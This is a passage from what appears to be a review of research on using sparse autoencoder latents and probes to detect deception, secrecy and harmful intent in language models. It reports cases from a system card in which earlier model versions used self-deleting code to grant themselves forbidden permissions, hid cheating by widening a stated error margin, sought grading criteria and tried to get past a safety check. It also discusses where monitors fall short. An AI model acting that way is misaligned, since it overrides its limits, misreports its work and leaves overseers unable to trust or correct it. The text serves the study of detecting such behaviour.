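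*Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025) found larger effects in the same model from steering latents related to deception and role-play. The average score on a truthfulness benchmark was 0.44 when the latents were suppressed and 0.20 when they were amplified. One of the latents, "tactical deception and misdirection methods", has the same label as one that made no difference in the snail game. A latent can therefore affect answers to factual questions without controlling a lie told to win a game.

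The main subject of that work was whether models say they are conscious. Suppressing the latents made the model say it was conscious, and amplifying them made it deny this. Concluding that the denials are lies would require something close to the third claim. The group of latents also included one for "actively roleplaying a character or persona", so the intervention changed role-play and deception together.

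Secrecy causes a similar problem in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (Lim, Leow and Chia, 2026). A transcoder is a relative of the SAE that learns to reproduce what part of a layer computes, instead of reconstructing the layer's activations. The researchers gave the small model Qwen3-4B a secret word, told it to keep the word hidden, and then asked for it. They classed an answer as deceptive whenever it didn't reveal the word, so even "I can't tell you", which misleads nobody, would count as deception.

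Suppressing two latents, "obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality", made the model reveal the word in every case where it had kept the word secret. Other pairs from the ten most common candidates did so 45.8% of the time on average. This is good evidence that the two latents affect secrecy, but it is a weaker test of their labels than it looks, because the researchers listed only latents that changed the answer when steered. The suppression was also severe, since it subtracted five times a latent's strength and so left the latent at minus four times its normal value instead of at zero.

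Amplifying the ten most common latents made 21% of the honest responses secretive, as expected, but it also made 50% of the secretive responses honest. Lim and colleagues tried only one steering strength, so it isn't clear whether weaker steering would have shifted responses in the expected direction.

Removing latents permanently is harder still. Kapelko (2025), in *Cyclic Ablation*, removed up to 50 supposed deception latents at a time from DistilGPT-2, a very small model, and then trained it on false statements. The model's deception score fell after each removal and recovered after each round of training. Over ten cycles, perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts ordinary text, rose from 41.5 to 56.5. Kapelko takes this as a sign that deception is entangled with general language ability. But training on false statements would teach almost any model to produce them, and the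 experiment did not test the effect of removing random latents.

### Harmful intent as a test case

A group of latents might detect an abstract concept even if no single latent does. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on harmful intent, meaning that a user is asking for help with something harmful. Harmful intent is abstract, like deception, but much easier to label.

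The team trained detectors on activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The 4,046 training prompts were a mix of harmful and harmless requests. Some of the harmful requests came with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text but asked only for something like a word count. The hardest test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with new jailbreaks and new harmless tasks.

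| Detector | Familiar kinds of prompt | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on raw activations | AUROC of 1.0 | AUROC of 0.999 |
| Best single latent | Much worse, even on the training prompts | Below the linear probe, though close in some cases after extra SAE training |
| Probe on about 20 latents | Near-perfect | Clearly worse than the linear probe |

On new prompts, probes using a few SAE latents did worse than ordinary probes. The team had expected the opposite, because they thought a few good latents would capture the concept itself, while an ordinary probe would also pick up accidental differences between the training sets. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

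Some of the information seems to be missing from the SAE. Linear probes scored lower on the SAE's reconstructions than on the raw activations, by about 0.002 for familiar prompts and 0.048 for new ones. Absorption can't explain that loss, because an absorbed direction is still in the reconstruction. The team suggests three other explanations and suspects a mixture of them. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of the model's own concepts, the SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly, or its latents may represent accidental cues just as well as the real signal.

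SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a spurious cue in the dataset. One latent separated the two classes well by detecting question marks, since only the harmless prompts contained questions. The team fixed this and other formatting differences before the comparison, so the linear probe benefited too. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* reports that simpler methods can find such cues about as well, and that adding SAE probes to a set of ordinary ones brings no consistent improvement.

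The DeepMind team gave fundamental SAE research lower priority after these results and similar ones elsewhere. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues mention that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also found that linear probes beat probes on SAE latents at detecting deception.

### Liars' Bench with raw activations and SAE latents

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, made a similar comparison for lies. They trained probes on 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration, using either raw activations from layer 31 of Gemma-2-27B or the 131,072 latents of an SAE for the same layer. They tested the probes on four sets of lies from Liars' Bench, a benchmark for lie detectors. Each cell in the table gives the AUROC for raw activations, then for SAE latents.

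| What the model lies about | Linear probe | Average of seven probes | Probe trained on the test set's own type of lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself, for instance whether it is human | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.66 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.92 |
| Whether it knows the user's gender | 0.51 / 0.46 | 0.53 / 0.51 | 0.77 / 0.78 |
| The answer to a hazardous multiple-choice question | 0.48 / 0.48 | 0.51 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.61 |
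| Whether it knows how to do something hazardous | 0.35 / 0.31 | 0.46 / 0.42 | 0.79 / 0.76 |

Linear probes did about as well on SAE latents as on raw activations, but they scored at or below chance in three of the four tests, so there was little performance to preserve. The last column is more informative because its probes did much better in most cases. They were trained on half of each test set and tested on the other half, using activations read after a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive. They did nearly as well on SAE latents as on raw activations, so the SAE seems to keep most of the information that separates these lies from honest answers. This could be true with any amount of absorption, because each probe could use all the latents at once.

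Moustafa and colleagues describe lies under harm pressure (the last two rows) as a partial exception where SAE latents help, but their results provide little support for this. On questions about hazardous knowledge, all seven probes had a lower AUROC with SAE latents. Only a few individual scores improved. For example, one non-linear probe caught 36% of the lies instead of 20% at its default threshold. The researchers did not test whether any of the differences were statistically significant.

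### Deception latents in a system card

Developers have also begun to use such latents on real training runs. The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (April 2026) describes how Anthropic monitored the model with an SAE during the later stages of training. An automated system built pairs of examples to find latents for a list of concepts, including deception, unsafe behaviour and cheating on tasks. Anthropic then sampled transcripts, recorded each latent's highest activation and flagged any above the 99th percentile of a reference set.

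Claude models sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded those in which the model under study was only reading about a concept or writing fiction about it. People then reviewed the most worrying of the remaining groups. The need to discard some groups suggests that the latents respond to the topic of deception and to fiction as well as to deceptive acts. A threshold at the 99th percentile also produces many false alarms when there are many latents. If 50 latents were independent, about 40% of ordinary transcripts would exceed at least one threshold.

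This seems a sensible use of imperfect latents, because a false alarm only takes some time to review. The method did find real problems. For example, a "strategic manipulation" latent fired while the model searched the file system for its grading criteria. But the card's account of the method gives only examples, not precision or recall, so readers can't tell from it how many deceptive transcripts the latents missed.

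The card also examines two rare cases in which earlier versions of the model covered up their actions. In one, the model used self-deleting code to give itself permissions it wasn't supposed to have. A comment in the code gave an innocent reason for the deletion, but latents for strategic manipulation and for concealed or deceptive actions fired as the model worked. In the other, a search accidentally returned the answer to the model's task. The model used the answer and widened its stated margin of error to avoid suspicion. No worrying latents were active when it wrote the search query, but latents for cheating became active once the answer appeared. This change within one transcript is better evidence than a single high activation.

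The system card concludes from these latents that the earlier versions were "aware their actions were deceptive". Correlation alone doesn't support that conclusion, because a latent for concealment could fire when the code resembles malware that hides itself, whatever the model represents about its own honesty. A second method, which describes activations in words, gave similar evidence, though Anthropic warns that it can invent details. The company was more careful in another case, where the model tried to get past a safety check. Anthropic took the secrecy latents in that case as a sign that the model was circumventing the check, but not that the model thought this was wrong.

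Steering also produced a reversal like the one in Lim and colleagues' experiment. Amplifying a latent for "unsafe and risky code" made the model less likely to search for login credentials, because it refused the task as unsafe. Suppressing the latent also made the search less likely, because the model no longer considered that approach. In some other cases, moderate amplification increased bad behaviour and stronger amplification reduced it. Anthropic suggests that the latents represent both an act and its wrongness. If so, the direction in which behaviour changes is a poor guide to whether a latent has the right label.

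### How to measure absorption for deception

Absorption could be measured directly in Llama 3.3 70B, which has a public SAE and is one of the models on which Von Klinski and colleagues' probe worked well. One could retrain the probe at the SAE's layer, collect the lies it detects but every latent labelled "deception" misses, and check them for absorption as Chanin and colleagues did for first letters.

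Detecting a latent that merges secrecy with deception requires different examples. A latent for secrecy should fire when a model openly refuses to reveal something, but not when it tells a lie that protects no secret. If it fires on both, it may have some deception mixed in. One way to check is to add latents to the SAE and train it further, as in the earlier test for hedging.

Because of the labelling problem described in the previous section, both measurements would cover known falsehoods and not strategic deception.
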